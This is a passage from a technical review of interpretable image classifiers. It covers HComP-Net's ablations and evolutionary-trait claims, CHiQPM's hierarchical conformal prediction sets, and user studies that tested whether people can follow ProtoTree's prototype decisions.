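Removing the over-specificity loss lowers accuracy by nearly 12 points but purity by only 0.04. This is probably because the model can't use missing parts as evidence, so when a species matches none of its group's prototypes, the model has no evidence for placing it in that group.

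A stronger over-specificity loss does not give better traits. At 40 times the chosen weight, the mask removed only 0.55% of the prototypes, but accuracy fell to 53.16% and prototype purity was 0.69, below the full model's 0.77. Nearly every prototype responded to something in every species of its group, but often not to the same part. The loss only requires a response in each species, so the prototypes can satisfy it without finding a common trait.

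The contrastive losses raise purity the most but lower accuracy by 11.6 points. Without them, the model reaches 81.62% on the same tree, 2.6 points below ConvNeXt-tiny, so a long chain of decisions can be accurate. PIP-Net uses the same contrastive losses without a tree and scores less than a point below ConvNeXt-tiny, so the drop seems to come from applying them at every node.

Manogaran and colleagues attribute HComP-Net's large lead over HPnet in purity to the contrastive losses. Their table only partly supports this, because purity without these losses is still 0.53, nearly four times HPnet's. The rest of the lead must come from the different network, the softmax across prototypes or the other new losses.

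### Placing species the model has never seen

To test whether HComP-Net could place a new species in the tree, Manogaran and colleagues left four bird species out of training and checked whether the model assigned photographs of them to the correct parent node.

| Unseen species | HPnet (%) | HComP-Net (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indigo Bunting | 49.2 | 96.67 |
| Bohemian Waxwing | 44.9 | 70.00 |
| Fish Crow | 10.55 | 53.33 |
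| Rock Wren | 10.22 | 53.33 |

HComP-Net did much better on all four species. Guessing would almost never succeed in a tree with 184 internal nodes, so even 53% is far above chance. But four species are a small sample, and all of them belong somewhere in the known tree. The paper does not test a bird from a lineage that the tree lacks. HComP-Net would still have to send such a bird down some branch because, unlike HPnet, it has no detector for novel classes.

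### Traits as hypotheses

The paper supports its claim about evolution mainly with examples. For the Western Grebe, it follows one path through three levels. A prototype near the neck separates grebes from cuckoos, albatrosses and fulmars, one around the eye separates them at the next level, and one on the bill separates the Western Grebe from the Horned Grebe. Among the fish, a prototype marks the dorsal fin of the goldfish and the spottail shiner, and this fin looks different in the skipjack herring.

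The researchers described these traits by looking at the pictures. They suggest that the neck prototype reflects neck length, but a small patch could equally have matched the neck's colour or texture. They gave no descriptions for the butterflies, spiders and turtles because the patterns were hard to put into words.

No independent biologists checked the traits in the published experiments, and the paper doesn't compare them with published lists of traits. The only outside check is a comparison with INTR's attention maps, some of which highlighted the same regions. This is weak support because both models learned from photographs of the same species, so agreement shows that a region helps to identify a bird but doesn't show that the bird inherited the feature.

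Manogaran and colleagues acknowledge much of this in the appendix. They say that some prototypes are hard to interpret without a biologist's expertise, and they show several matching photographs for each to make interpretation less subjective. They also warn that 190 species do not represent all birds, so adding species could change which traits appear to be shared. For example, both pelican species in the collection have a pale crown, but other pelicans might not. They therefore describe the model, fairly, as a system for generating hypotheses, and the project page refers to "potential" evolutionary traits.

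HComP-Net is also not designed to identify *convergence*, in which separate lineages evolve similar features independently. That would require information about habitat, diet or behaviour, which the model doesn't have. *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning* (2026) claims that an ordinary image network trained on birds already separates inherited features from convergent ones. Its evidence is that a few directions in the network's internal representation follow the evolutionary tree much more closely than the others do. This shows that the representation reflects ancestry, but the remaining directions could reflect lighting or pose as well as convergence.

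### Later work on finding traits

*Prompt-CAM* (Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues, 2025), a later method by a team that includes several of the HComP-Net researchers, finds traits without prototypes or a tree. It adapts pre-trained vision transformers to locate the traits that distinguish similar species, whereas HComP-Net looks for traits that a group of species shares.

Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, object that prototype models learn features only for the classification task they are trained on. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a network's patch vectors as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, here 16,384. Training needs no species labels. The labels come in afterwards, to rank the features by how well each one separates two groups of photographs:

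selectivity = 2 × |*p* − 0.5|

Here *p* is the share of all pairs in which the first group's photograph has the higher value, where each pair has one photograph from each group and a tie counts as half. A feature has a selectivity of 1 if the first group's photograph has the higher value in every pair, 0.5 if it does in three quarters of pairs, and about 0 if the feature is unrelated to the groups.

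Beattie and colleagues tested the ranking on *Heliconius* butterflies, the genus that HComP-Net also used. These butterflies are a hard test because separate lineages mimic each other's wing patterns. For several pairs of mimics, features near the top of the ranking matched the marks that experts use to tell them apart. HComP-Net has no such check against known traits. But Beattie and colleagues' method compares two groups at a time and does not place a trait on a branch of the tree, and they leave finding previously unknown traits to future work.

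HComP-Net takes the evolutionary tree as given, so the traits it finds are not independent evidence that the tree is correct. *Morphology-Aware Multimodal Representation Learning for Insect Phylogenetic Reconstruction* (2026) instead reconstructs the tree from photographs of rove beetles. It trains a vision transformer to match the photographs with curated written descriptions of each genus, then passes the image vectors to a statistical method that infers how the beetles are related. The vectors suit this method, but a person can't read a trait from them as easily as from a picture of a crown or a fin.

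## CHiQPM: stopping at a group of classes when the model is unsure

HComP-Net always follows its tree down to a single species, even when the evidence is weak. CHiQPM (Calibrated Hierarchical QPM; Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) can stop earlier and answer with a group of similar species. It builds the group from a small hierarchy that it constructs for each image, and uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to decide how large the group has to be.

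### Five shared features per class

CHiQPM extends *QPM* (Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, 2025). Training begins with an ordinary network such as ResNet50, whose last layer produces 2,048 features. Each feature is a map over the image, and the map's average is the feature's *activation*. An optimisation program then selects 50 features and assigns exactly five to each class. The network then trains further with this assignment fixed, so the features adapt to their classes.

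The score of a class is the unweighted sum of the activations of its five features. The model sets below-average activations to zero, so a missing part never counts as evidence. With 200 bird species and 50 features, each feature is assigned to 20 species on average, and only about 11 features are active in a typical photograph.

CHiQPM's features are not prototypes, because they have no stored examples. Projection ties each prototype to a training patch that a person can look at, whereas people see a CHiQPM feature as a heat map on several photographs and have to work out what the highlighted areas have in common. The advantage is that one feature can represent a red eye in any species, while a ProtoPNet prototype belongs to a single class. Norrenbrock and colleagues also criticize ProtoTree for having class-specific prototypes, which is less fair because all the species below a node share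 its prototype.

CHiQPM is designed to make similar classes differ in only one feature, so that a person can point to the difference. For the birds, the target is at least 100 pairs of species that share four of their five features. In a smaller version with three features per class, the Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird differ only in a feature that responds to the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye.

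To separate a pair like the two cowbirds, the usual cross-entropy loss adjusts almost only the feature that differs. In Norrenbrock and colleagues' toy example, the gradient on that feature is about 4,000 times larger than on the shared ones. The red-eye feature would then respond to anything else that marks a Bronzed Cowbird. An extra loss term counters this by rewarding activation in all the features of the correct class and penalising it in the rest. Without this term, accuracy stays at 85.3%, but the share of active features rises from 22.3% to 39.9%.

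### A hierarchy for one photograph

For each photograph, CHiQPM ranks every class's features from most to least active. It then groups the classes by how many of their top features match the predicted class's, in the same order. Level 1 contains every class with the same strongest feature, level 2 every class with the same two strongest, and level 5 only the predicted class.

To predict a single class, the model adds up five activations for each class and picks the largest total, without using the hierarchy. A displayed path from "black neck" to "red eye" therefore lists the real evidence for the label, but the model did not follow that path step by step. The hierarchy affects the prediction only when the model predicts a group of classes, because it determines which classes are included.

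### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of classes that contains the true class at a chosen rate, called the *coverage*. It needs a *calibration set* of labelled images that the model did not train on. Den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025) describe the standard procedure in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*.

Suppose we have nine calibration photographs and want 80% coverage. We score each photograph as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true species, so a higher score means a worse fit. Sorted, the scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.95. The threshold is the score at position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70, so the set for a new photograph includes every species with a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives the Bronzed Cowbird 0.45, the Shiny Cowbird 0.35, the Red-winged Blackbird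 0.15 and the Common Raven 0.05, the set contains the two cowbirds.

This works if the nine calibration photographs and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all ten come at random from the same source. The number for the new photograph's true species is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, and in eight of them it does not exceed the threshold. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate.

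The method in this example is called THR. Another common method, APS, measures the misfit of a class as the sum of all the probabilities at least as high as its own. APS aims to maintain coverage on difficult images as well as on average, and usually produces larger sets than THR.

### How the threshold sets the size of the group

CHiQPM keeps the calibration step but measures fit by position in the hierarchy. It first finds the deepest level that would still reach the target if the model always answered with the whole group at that level. Suppose the level 1 group contains the true species in eight of the nine calibration photographs, and the level 2 group contains it in seven. With a target of 80%, the limit is level 1, because level 2 covers only 78%.

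Every class outside the limit gets a *support* of zero. (Support is the paper's misfit score with the sign reversed.) For a class inside it,

support = activations of the features shared beyond the limit + activation of the next feature

For each class, the "next feature" is the first one that the class does not share with the predicted class. For the predicted class itself, it is the last feature. Norrenbrock and colleagues corrected this formula after the paper's first publication.

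If the supports of the true species in the nine photographs are 3.2, 3.0, 2.7, 2.5, 2.1, 1.8, 1.4, 0.9 and 0, the threshold is the eighth highest, 0.9. The table uses three features per class and gives invented activations for a new photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird whose red eye is barely visible.

| Species | Activations, strongest first | Total | Top features shared | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
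| Bronzed Cowbird | black neck 2.0, thin bill 1.2, red eye 0.1 | 3.3 | all | 1.3 |
| Shiny Cowbird | black neck 2.0, thin bill 1.2, purple gloss 0 | 3.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Red-winged Blackbird | black neck 2.0, thin bill 1.2, red shoulder 0 | 3.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Common Raven | black neck 2.0, heavy bill 0.4, shaggy throat 0 | 2.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Black-billed Cuckoo | thin bill 1.2, long tail 0.9, white belly 0.5 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |

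The first three species pass the threshold, so the model answers with a group of black birds that share neck and bill features. In a clearer photograph, the red eye might have an activation of 2.4 and become the Bronzed Cowbird's strongest feature. None of the other four species has that feature, so their supports drop to zero and the model answers only "Bronzed Cowbird".

The cuckoo has a higher total than the raven but less support, because its strongest feature is different. The hierarchy can therefore rank classes differently from the model's own scores, which reduces efficiency somewhat.

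### Accuracy and set sizes

With ResNet50, CHiQPM is only slightly less accurate than the same network without the five-feature restriction. ProtoPool and PIP-Net are flat prototype models. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0 | 86.5 | – |
| ProtoPool | 79.4 | 87.5 | – |
| QPM | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 |

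On the birds and cars, the gain over QPM is within the variation between training runs, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, CHiQPM more than halves the gap to ResNet50. Norrenbrock and colleagues do not include ProtoTree in the comparison.

The next table shows the average number of species per answer on the birds. The level limits follow from the coverage of each complete level. THR and APS use the same trained CHiQPM but ignore the hierarchy.

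| Target coverage | Level limit | Coverage of the whole level | Size of the whole level | CHiQPM | THR | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 4 | 89.5% | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 6.30 |
| 90% | 3 | 91.6% | 2.12 | 1.73 | 1.32 | 7.20 |
| 92.5% | 2 | 93.8% | 4.43 | 2.94 | 1.67 | 8.54 |
| 95% | 1 | 96.5% | 20.17 | 9.05 | 2.41 | 11.3 |

Norrenbrock and colleagues call these sizes competitive. That is fair at 88%, but at 95% CHiQPM needs nearly four times as many species as THR. The limit moves in whole levels, and the step from level 2 to level 1 adds about 16 species. CHiQPM beats APS throughout, but APS is designed for a harder goal, so THR is the better comparison.

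The pattern is similar on the other datasets. On the cars, CHiQPM averages 1.25 types at 95% coverage, close to THR's 1.15, but at 99.75% it averages 8.25 types and THR averages 2.09. At 99.9%, CHiQPM's average answer contains 74 of the 196 types, which is too many to explain much. On ImageNet, CHiQPM averages 4.58 classes at 85% coverage, compared with 1.87 for THR.

CHiQPM's sets are larger, but the species in them are more alike. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured this using the 312 visual attributes that people annotated in the bird dataset, and CHiQPM's sets had the most similar species at every size. Part of this similarity comes from the shared features and not from the hierarchy, since the species in THR's sets also became much more alike when THR used CHiQPM's scores.

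### Groups with names

CHiQPM doesn't name its groups. The user sees which species share a black neck and a thin bill, and has to name the group. Other methods apply conformal prediction to a taxonomy supplied in advance, so that an unsure model can answer "spider", much as HPnet could label an unfamiliar forklift a vehicle. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) does this for ImageNet. The method in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) gives smaller prediction sets if an answer may combine several nodes of the taxonomy.

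Using named groups of classes makes answers shorter but usually broader. Den Hengst and colleagues report that on ImageNet, with a target of 98%, ordinary conformal sets contained 11.0 classes on average. Their method's sets averaged 3.7 entries, which together covered 85.9 classes.

### "Similar to how a human reasons"

Norrenbrock and colleagues say that CHiQPM narrows down its answer "similar to how a human would reason", and Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues repeat this in *Extended Abstract for CHiQPM*. No test with people supports the claim. The original paper leaves human studies to future work and states that it involved no research with human subjects.

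The paper does offer indirect evidence, mostly about what the features represent:

- *Structural Grounding* checks whether species that people annotated as similar also share features in the model. CHiQPM scores 75.0 and QPM 47.9.
- *Feature Alignment* measures how closely the features follow the annotated attributes, and it doubled from 1.9 to 3.8.
- *Contrastiveness* measures how cleanly each feature separates into "on" and "off". CHiQPM scores at least 99.9 on all three datasets, partly because it sets every inactive feature to exactly zero.
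- *SID@5* measures whether the five strongest features respond to different places in the image. Here CHiQPM did worse than QPM, slightly on the birds (88.1 against 90.1) and clearly on ImageNet (42.9 against 64.1).

Good scores on the first two suggest that the model uses distinctions people also recognise, but neither measures the order in which people use them. CHiQPM orders features by activation, so it starts with the one the network detects most strongly, while a birdwatcher might start with the one that best separates the likely candidates.

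The order also changes from one photograph to the next, unlike the questions in a printed identification key. A fixed order for each species would let people learn its path once, but it makes the groups less reliable. When Norrenbrock and colleagues tried this, even level 1 contained the true species only 89.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% when the order could change. The limit of five features has some basis in George Miller's 1956 psychology paper on how much information people can process at once. That paper supports short explanations in general, including a flat list of five features.

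In a preference study by Den Hengst and colleagues, annotators chose the hierarchical set over the flat one in 57% of text examples and 71% of ImageNet examples. But the annotators were the researchers themselves, and they could usually tell which method had produced each set. The sets also used named categories, so the result may not apply to CHiQPM.

### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee applies to the set of labels and holds only on average. Coverage of 92.5% could mean 99% for half of the species and 86% for the other half. The guarantee also assumes exchangeable data, so it can fail if the camera or the season changes. *Conformal prediction and people* (2024) warns that guarantees may mislead in such settings, although in a related study of people using prediction sets, coverage fell only a little on altered images.

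CHiQPM also loosens the guarantee slightly, because it chooses the level limit from the same photographs that set the threshold, while the argument about ten equally likely places assumes that the scoring rule was fixed beforehand. Den Hengst and colleagues tested a more aggressive kind of selection, picking the most convenient of several calibrated sets for each image. Without a correction for this, coverage on ImageNet was 93.2% instead of the intended 98%. The effect should be much smaller for CHiQPM, which makes one choice for all images from a handful of levels and uses 2,000 calibration photographs for the birds. In the experiments, its coverage reached the target or came very close.

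The coverage guarantee does not apply to the explanation. Random scores for each species would also reach 90% coverage, with groups of about 180 of the 200 species, so coverage can't show that the "red eye" feature responds to red eyes. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that 83.4% of the model's heat map falls on the bird, compared with 75.8% for ResNet50. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the right part of the bird is responsible. They concede that some ImageNet maps do not seem to highlight the region the feature responds to.

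A feature can also respond to several unrelated things. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained QPM on a mix of bird and car photographs and found features that responded to both. They then split each feature into separate concepts, which separated the birds from the cars perfectly. On ImageNet, the split version reached the same 88% coverage as the original QPM with APS sets 66% as large. These experiments used QPM, but CHiQPM builds its features in much the same way, and its developers list mixed features among its limitations.

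## Tests of prototype trees on people

Most designers of prototype trees say their models are easy to follow, but few have checked this with people. Three studies by other researchers tested ProtoTree with people. Participants could follow a decision tree in principle, but they often could not tell whether a prototype matched a photograph, and every step of a ProtoTree depends on that judgement.

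### How HIVE tested ProtoTree

The most detailed tests are in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), by Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind ViT-NeT. They ran 19 studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, with 50 participants in each. The studies covered ProtoTree, ProtoPNet and two methods that explain a label with a heat map, GradCAM and BagNet. Participants typically had heard of machine learning or knew the basics.

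For the prototype models, Kim and colleagues used photographs from CUB-200-2011 and hid the species names, so that participants had to rely on the explanation rather than their knowledge of birds. They used a ProtoTree that Nauta and colleagues had trained, which had an accuracy of 81.7%. They removed the similarity scores from its explanations to find out what people themselves considered similar. They also turned the path to run down the page from root to leaf.

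In pilot studies, the tree overwhelmed participants. Kim and colleagues describe it as having 511 decision nodes and up to 10 steps, and the supplementary material for *HIVE* (2022) calls it a pruned tree. However, 511 is the size of a full tree of depth 9 and almost certainly the count before pruning, which left Nauta and colleagues with about 200 nodes. The discrepancy doesn't affect the scores, because nobody had to read the whole tree in the main studies. But if the pilot participants saw the pruned version, about 200 nodes were already too many, although Nauta and colleagues had suggested that their tree was compact enough to print out and hand to someone.

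Kim and colleagues therefore simplified the task. When participants had to choose a species, they saw the model's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves. At each of these two nodes, they judged whether the prototype was present in the photograph. Before starting, they practised on a small tree that sorted fruit into five classes, with one worked example and two exercises followed by the correct answers.

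### Two decisions, four species

Two yes-or-no decisions lead to four possible species. Each participant did this for ten photographs that the model had classified correctly, so the right species was also the model's prediction. The task is therefore a small forward simulation, in which people try to reproduce the last part of the model's path by eye.

Participants chose the right species 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With 50 participants, that difference is too large to be luck, but it is small. If the two decisions were equally hard and independent, people got each one right about 58% of the time (0.58 × 0.58 ≈ 0.34). Someone who recognised the right branch at one node in six and guessed at the rest would do equally well.

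If a person chose correctly 58% of the time at each node, they would get all eight decisions on a typical path right about 1.3% of the time. This is only a rough estimate of how people would do on whole paths, because errors may cluster and the last two nodes may not be typical. Nauta and colleagues think prototypes are clearer near the leaves than near the root, which would make the last nodes easier. But the last nodes also have to separate the species that look most alike, which is hard for someone who doesn't know birds.

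### Judging a finished explanation

In another study, participants saw ten predictions one at a time, each with its explanation. Half of the predictions were correct. For each prediction, participants chose one of four answers, from "confident" that it was incorrect to "confident" that it was correct.

In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants shown ProtoTree explanations accepted 66.0% of the correct species predictions and 62.8% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues call this tendency to accept wrong predictions confirmation bias, and they found it with all four methods they tested.

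Individual scores on each half of the task had a standard deviation of about 34 points, but the standard deviation of overall scores was only about 15. If scores on the two halves were unrelated, it would be about 24. So people who accepted more right predictions probably also accepted more wrong ones. Participants seem to have differed mainly in how readily they believed any explanation, and much less in how well they could tell good explanations from bad ones.

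That study did not use the order of the tree, so Kim and colleagues ran a second version in which participants picked the first step they disagreed with. Picking a step presumably counted as rejecting the prediction. They scored 52.8%, where chance is 50%. Kim and colleagues report 53.6% for the original version, although the two halves in their table average 51.6%. None of these figures is reliably different from chance.

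Nauta and colleagues argue that when ProtoTree makes a mistake, a person can easily find the responsible node by retracing the tree's decisions. HIVE is the closest anyone has come to testing this, one of ProtoTree's main claimed advantages. HIVE's participants saw the decision path but could not reliably tell whether the prediction was wrong.

The idea of a decision tree was probably not the cause. When participants had to judge whether the fruit tree's prediction was correct, they gave the right answer 86.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that people understood how decision trees work, which is mostly fair. But each question had two possible answers, so the score would be the same if 73% of participants knew the answer and the rest guessed. Up to about a quarter of participants may not have followed even a tree about fruit.

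Participants' own ratings gave little sign of these problems. On a scale where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good", they rated their understanding of ProtoTree at 3.7 on average both before and after the first version of the task. The average fell to 3.4 only after they learned their scores. A study that relied on such ratings alone would have found ProtoTree's interpretability close to "good".

Kim and colleagues also asked participants how accurate an unexplained model would have to be before they preferred it to ProtoTree, whose explanations had not helped them to spot errors. In the first version, participants on average required it to be 3.8 percentage points more accurate than ProtoTree for recognising birds, and 5.1 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as self-driving cars.

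### The gap between human and model similarity

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching region of the photograph, from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). The correlation between these ratings and ProtoTree's similarity scores was 0.06, so the scores accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in the ratings.

Participants' ratings were consistent with their decisions. They rated a prediction's prototypes at 2.4 on average when they accepted it and 2.0 when they rejected it. They were using the ProtoTree explanation as intended, believing the prediction if the parts matched, but they didn't see the same matches as the model. Even 2.4 is slightly on the "not similar" side of the scale.

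There are at least two possible explanations for the gap. The network may respond to properties that people don't notice, or ProtoTree's rectangles may show the wrong place, as the deletion tests by Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest. People looking at the wrong part of a bird could agree with the model only by chance. Repeating the ratings with better-placed crops would show how much of the gap comes from the display, without requiring a new model.

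Kim and colleagues report a similar gap for ProtoPNet, but on weaker evidence. The rank correlations were −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in the other. A negative value seems to indicate agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the most similar prototype. Kim and colleagues treat neither correlation as significant (p = 0.49 and 0.12). These are the p-values that ten data points would give. With so few points, only a correlation stronger than about 0.63 would be significant, so the studies could easily have missed a moderate agreement between people and ProtoPNet.

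### Tree against flat scoring

ProtoPNet did better than ProtoTree on every task that HIVE gave to both.

| Task | Chance | ProtoTree | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right species out of four | 25% | 33.8% | 54.5% |
| Accepting a right prediction | 50% | 66.0% | 73.2% |
| Rejecting a wrong prediction | 50% | 37.2% | 46.4% |
| Average length of a study | – | 10.4 minutes | 13.6 minutes |

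Participants did different tasks with the two models, which complicates the apparent clear win for flat scoring in the first row. With ProtoPNet, they saw only four photographs, each with explanations for the model's four highest-scoring species, and picked the species whose explanation convinced them most. This ProtoPNet had 1,669 prototypes for 200 species, or about eight per species, so each choice was based on roughly 33 pairs of pictures, compared with two decisions for ProtoTree.

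Part of the 21-point gap reflects a real difference between the models, because a single misreading does more damage in a tree. But the simplifications also changed how hard each task was. ProtoTree's participants were given every decision except the last two, while ProtoPNet's participants had to choose among only 4 of the 200 species. Nobody knows which simplification helped more, so the gap can't be read as the accuracy lost by using a tree.

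The heat map results show how much the display matters. Participants who saw GradCAM's maps chose the right species 71.2% of the time when the model was right, well above the rates for both prototype models. But GradCAM's four maps shared one colour scale, so people could pick the strongest one. Kim and colleagues had removed the equivalent clue from the prototype models by hiding the similarity scores.

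The times are also hard to compare. Each is an average over all of a method's studies and includes the introduction and the questions at the end. In the choice task, participants handled four photographs for ProtoPNet and ten for ProtoTree.

The middle two rows make a fairer comparison, because both groups judged one explanation at a time on the same scale. ProtoPNet leads by 7 points on right predictions and by 9 on wrong ones. Individual scores varied so much that neither lead is statistically clear with 50 people per group.

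Even if ProtoPNet's average lead of 8.2 points over ProtoTree is real, it may have nothing to do with whether the explanation is a sequence or a list. ProtoPNet's prototypes come from photographs of the predicted species, so its explanation also shows people examples of that species. ProtoTree's prototypes can come from other species. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of such examples by adding three photographs of the predicted species to heat-map explanations. On birds, the average score rose from 52.6% to 60.0% for GradCAM and from 59.0% to 64.0% for BagNet, gains similar in size to ProtoPNet's lead. Adding example photographs of the predicted species to ProtoTree's leaves would be an easy way to test whether they close the gap.

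Kim and colleagues list the small groups and the artificial setting among their study's limitations, and say that an ideal study would use experts or real users. This matters more for a bird classifier than for most, because a birdwatcher knows what an eye stripe is and where to look for one, and might do much better than 58% per node.

### Guessing the class from its prototypes

Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, based an experiment on the *Guess Who?* comparison. They trained ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 everyday classes such as snowmobiles, and used ten of the classes so that nobody would need expert knowledge. Fifteen people tried to name a class from its prototypes. They got 98% right with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. If they chose from the ten classes,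 guessing would give 10%.

The same people then saw each prototype with its class and said whether it was useful for identifying the class. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's got full marks, even though people could nearly always name the class from ProtoPNet's set.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues attribute ProtoTree's lower score to the prototypes early in the path, which are often general and irrelevant to the class at the end. They examined two paths on the far right of their trees, where nearly every prototype counts as present. They could barely understand the first prototype on the path to the Western Grebe. On the path to the snowmobile, they would almost have guessed an airplane if the last prototype had not shown snow.

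The classes share the tree's prototypes, so if the photograph that supplied the root's prototype shows an airplane, the explanation for every class on the "present" side includes a piece of that airplane.

The experiment is a lopsided test of whether people can follow a tree, though. ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for a snowmobile are all pieces of snowmobiles, so users only have to recognise one object from several fragments. A path through a tree instead records how the model narrowed down the candidates. In the board game, the answers are useful because the player can see all the faces and turns them down one by one. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' users had to identify a class from the pictures, which is closer to playing without the board. A fairer version would show at each node which classes are still possible on each branch.

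Their own inspection of simpler pictures gives a better idea of what can go wrong along a path. They made images of three-dimensional shapes in three classes:

- class 0 has a cube, a sphere and a cone
- class 1 has a sphere, a cylinder and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles)
- class 2 has a cone, a torus and an icosphere

A tree of depth 2 assigned images to class 2 when two prototypes were absent, one showing part of an icosphere and the other a sphere. The missing sphere is a good reason, since class 2 is the only class without one. The missing icosphere makes no sense to a person, because every image of class 2 contains an icosphere. The tree used the vector at that node for something other than what its picture suggests. With even simpler classes, each made of two shapes that no other class shared, the tree mostly followed a logical structure, but one prototype showing the edges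 of a cube matched a sphere in a test image.

ProtoTree did better than ProtoPNet in one respect, its stability when an image changes. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped a test photograph or rotated it by 25 degrees, ProtoTree kept the same path, while some of ProtoPNet's best matches switched to prototypes from other classes. The difference remained when they trained ProtoPNet with the kinds of altered photographs used to train ProtoTree. The researchers suggest that a model with fewer prototypes may have larger distances between them, making its results less sensitive to small changes, but they say that this needs more investigation. A stable path is valuable to someone who has to rely on it, but it can still be unreadable.

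### The test that left ProtoTree out

In the third study, *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili argued that HIVE had several flaws. They thought ratings on a fine scale were unreliable when people have no shared idea of what each number means. They also thought the rectangles that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree draw can cover much more than the region that responded, and that hiding the model's scores gives people a different task from the model's.

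The researchers trained six prototype models, including ProtoTree, on birds, cars and seven classes of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They replaced the ratings with choices between two options, which were easier to answer consistently. Mechanical Turk workers needed a perfect score on a qualification test, and the researchers excluded those who failed hidden check questions. For each prototype, workers saw an outline around the area where the response was above 70%, instead of a rectangle.

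Workers judged whether a ProtoTree prototype marked a relevant part of its subject and, separately, whether the prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph showed the same thing. The table includes TesNet, a flat model that did best on both, for comparison.

| Share of cases (%) | ProtoTree | ProtoPNet | TesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype acceptable | 89.56 | 65.50 | 95.18 |
| Prototype preferred to another model's | 63.64 | 51.65 | 73.26 |
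| Match acceptable | 34.97 | 40.41 | 42.98 |
| Match preferred to another model's | 51.93 | 64.47 | 71.88 |

ProtoTree's prototypes are easy to recognise, but only about a third of its matches look like matches to people. The recognition test was not demanding. Workers had to imagine someone pointing at the marked region and saying that the picture showed a bird because of it. A clear photograph of an eye passes that test, but a node in a tree has to separate some birds from others, and an eye may not help with that.

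The second result supports HIVE's finding with a different method, different workers and a different network. It also makes HIVE's rating scale and rectangles less likely to be the problem. The display could still be part of the problem, because the outlines come from a heat map that may mark the wrong place.

Davoodi and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to all these models. Training only requires a photograph to be closer to the right prototypes than to the wrong ones, not that the match look good. They trained a TesNet with just seven prototypes, one for each class of cat or dog, and it reached about 88% accuracy although the matches were very poor. They suspect that having few prototypes makes a model easier to understand but its matches worse. ProtoTree's matches fit this idea, since it has about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet. But Deformable ProtoPNet, another flat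 model, doesn't have so few prototypes and did equally badly, at 35.03%, so the number of prototypes can't fully explain the poor matches.

Their last experiment tested the decision process. Workers saw the ten prototypes that responded most strongly to a photograph, sorted from strongest to weakest, each with its relative confidence and a number for its class. They then guessed which class the model had chosen. They were right 96.01% of the time for ProtoPNet and 92.86% for TesNet, but only 48.77% for ProtoPool, where one prototype can belong to several classes. The experiment included only photographs for which those ten prototypes alone gave the model's usual answer.

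Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of this experiment for two reasons. They say, correctly, that a tree doesn't fit the design, which assumes a final layer that adds everything up. They also say that HIVE's tests were adequate for a tree and that its researchers had found the tree structure interpretable by humans.

That second reason goes beyond what HIVE measured, and a reader who knows only the later paper would think that ProtoTree had been tested and found easy to follow. HIVE's participants did well on the fruit tree. On ProtoTree itself, they were at chance when judging whole explanations and not far above it when making the last two decisions. The other nodes they saw already had the model's decisions filled in, because the full tree had been too much for the pilot participants. Kim and colleagues report that people perform relatively poorly on ProtoTree although they understand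 how a decision tree works.

The two studies also define "following" a model differently. In Davoodi and colleagues' experiment, if six of the ten rows carry the number 14, the answer is almost certainly 14, and a worker can give it without looking at the birds. The 96% result shows that people can carry out ProtoPNet's last step when given the results of all the earlier steps. HIVE hid those results, and its participants scored 54.5% with ProtoPNet. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but much of the drop probably comes from having to judge the pictures instead of reading the model's scores.

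ProtoTree would probably have done very well under Davoodi and colleagues' rules, scoring about as high as ProtoPNet, because if every node is marked "present" or "absent", a person only has to follow the arrows to the leaf. That score would have provided almost no evidence about the prototypes, but it would have shown whether people can keep track of eight steps when each decision is made for them, a question HIVE leaves open.

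### Studies since 2024

HIVE still appears to be the only study in which people chose branches in a prototype tree themselves. More recent studies have tested related questions on other kinds of models.

The question most like the one at a tree node comes from *DisParQ* (2026), a method that finds part concepts in large pre-trained vision models. Participants saw several training patches illustrating one prototype, next to a new photograph with four lettered regions. They had to choose the region that matched the prototype, or "none of the above". They were right 69% of the time for DisParQ's prototypes, 60% for those of the flat network PIP-Net and 52% for those of a third method, CFM. The 120 participants were in three groups that saw different sets of prototypes.

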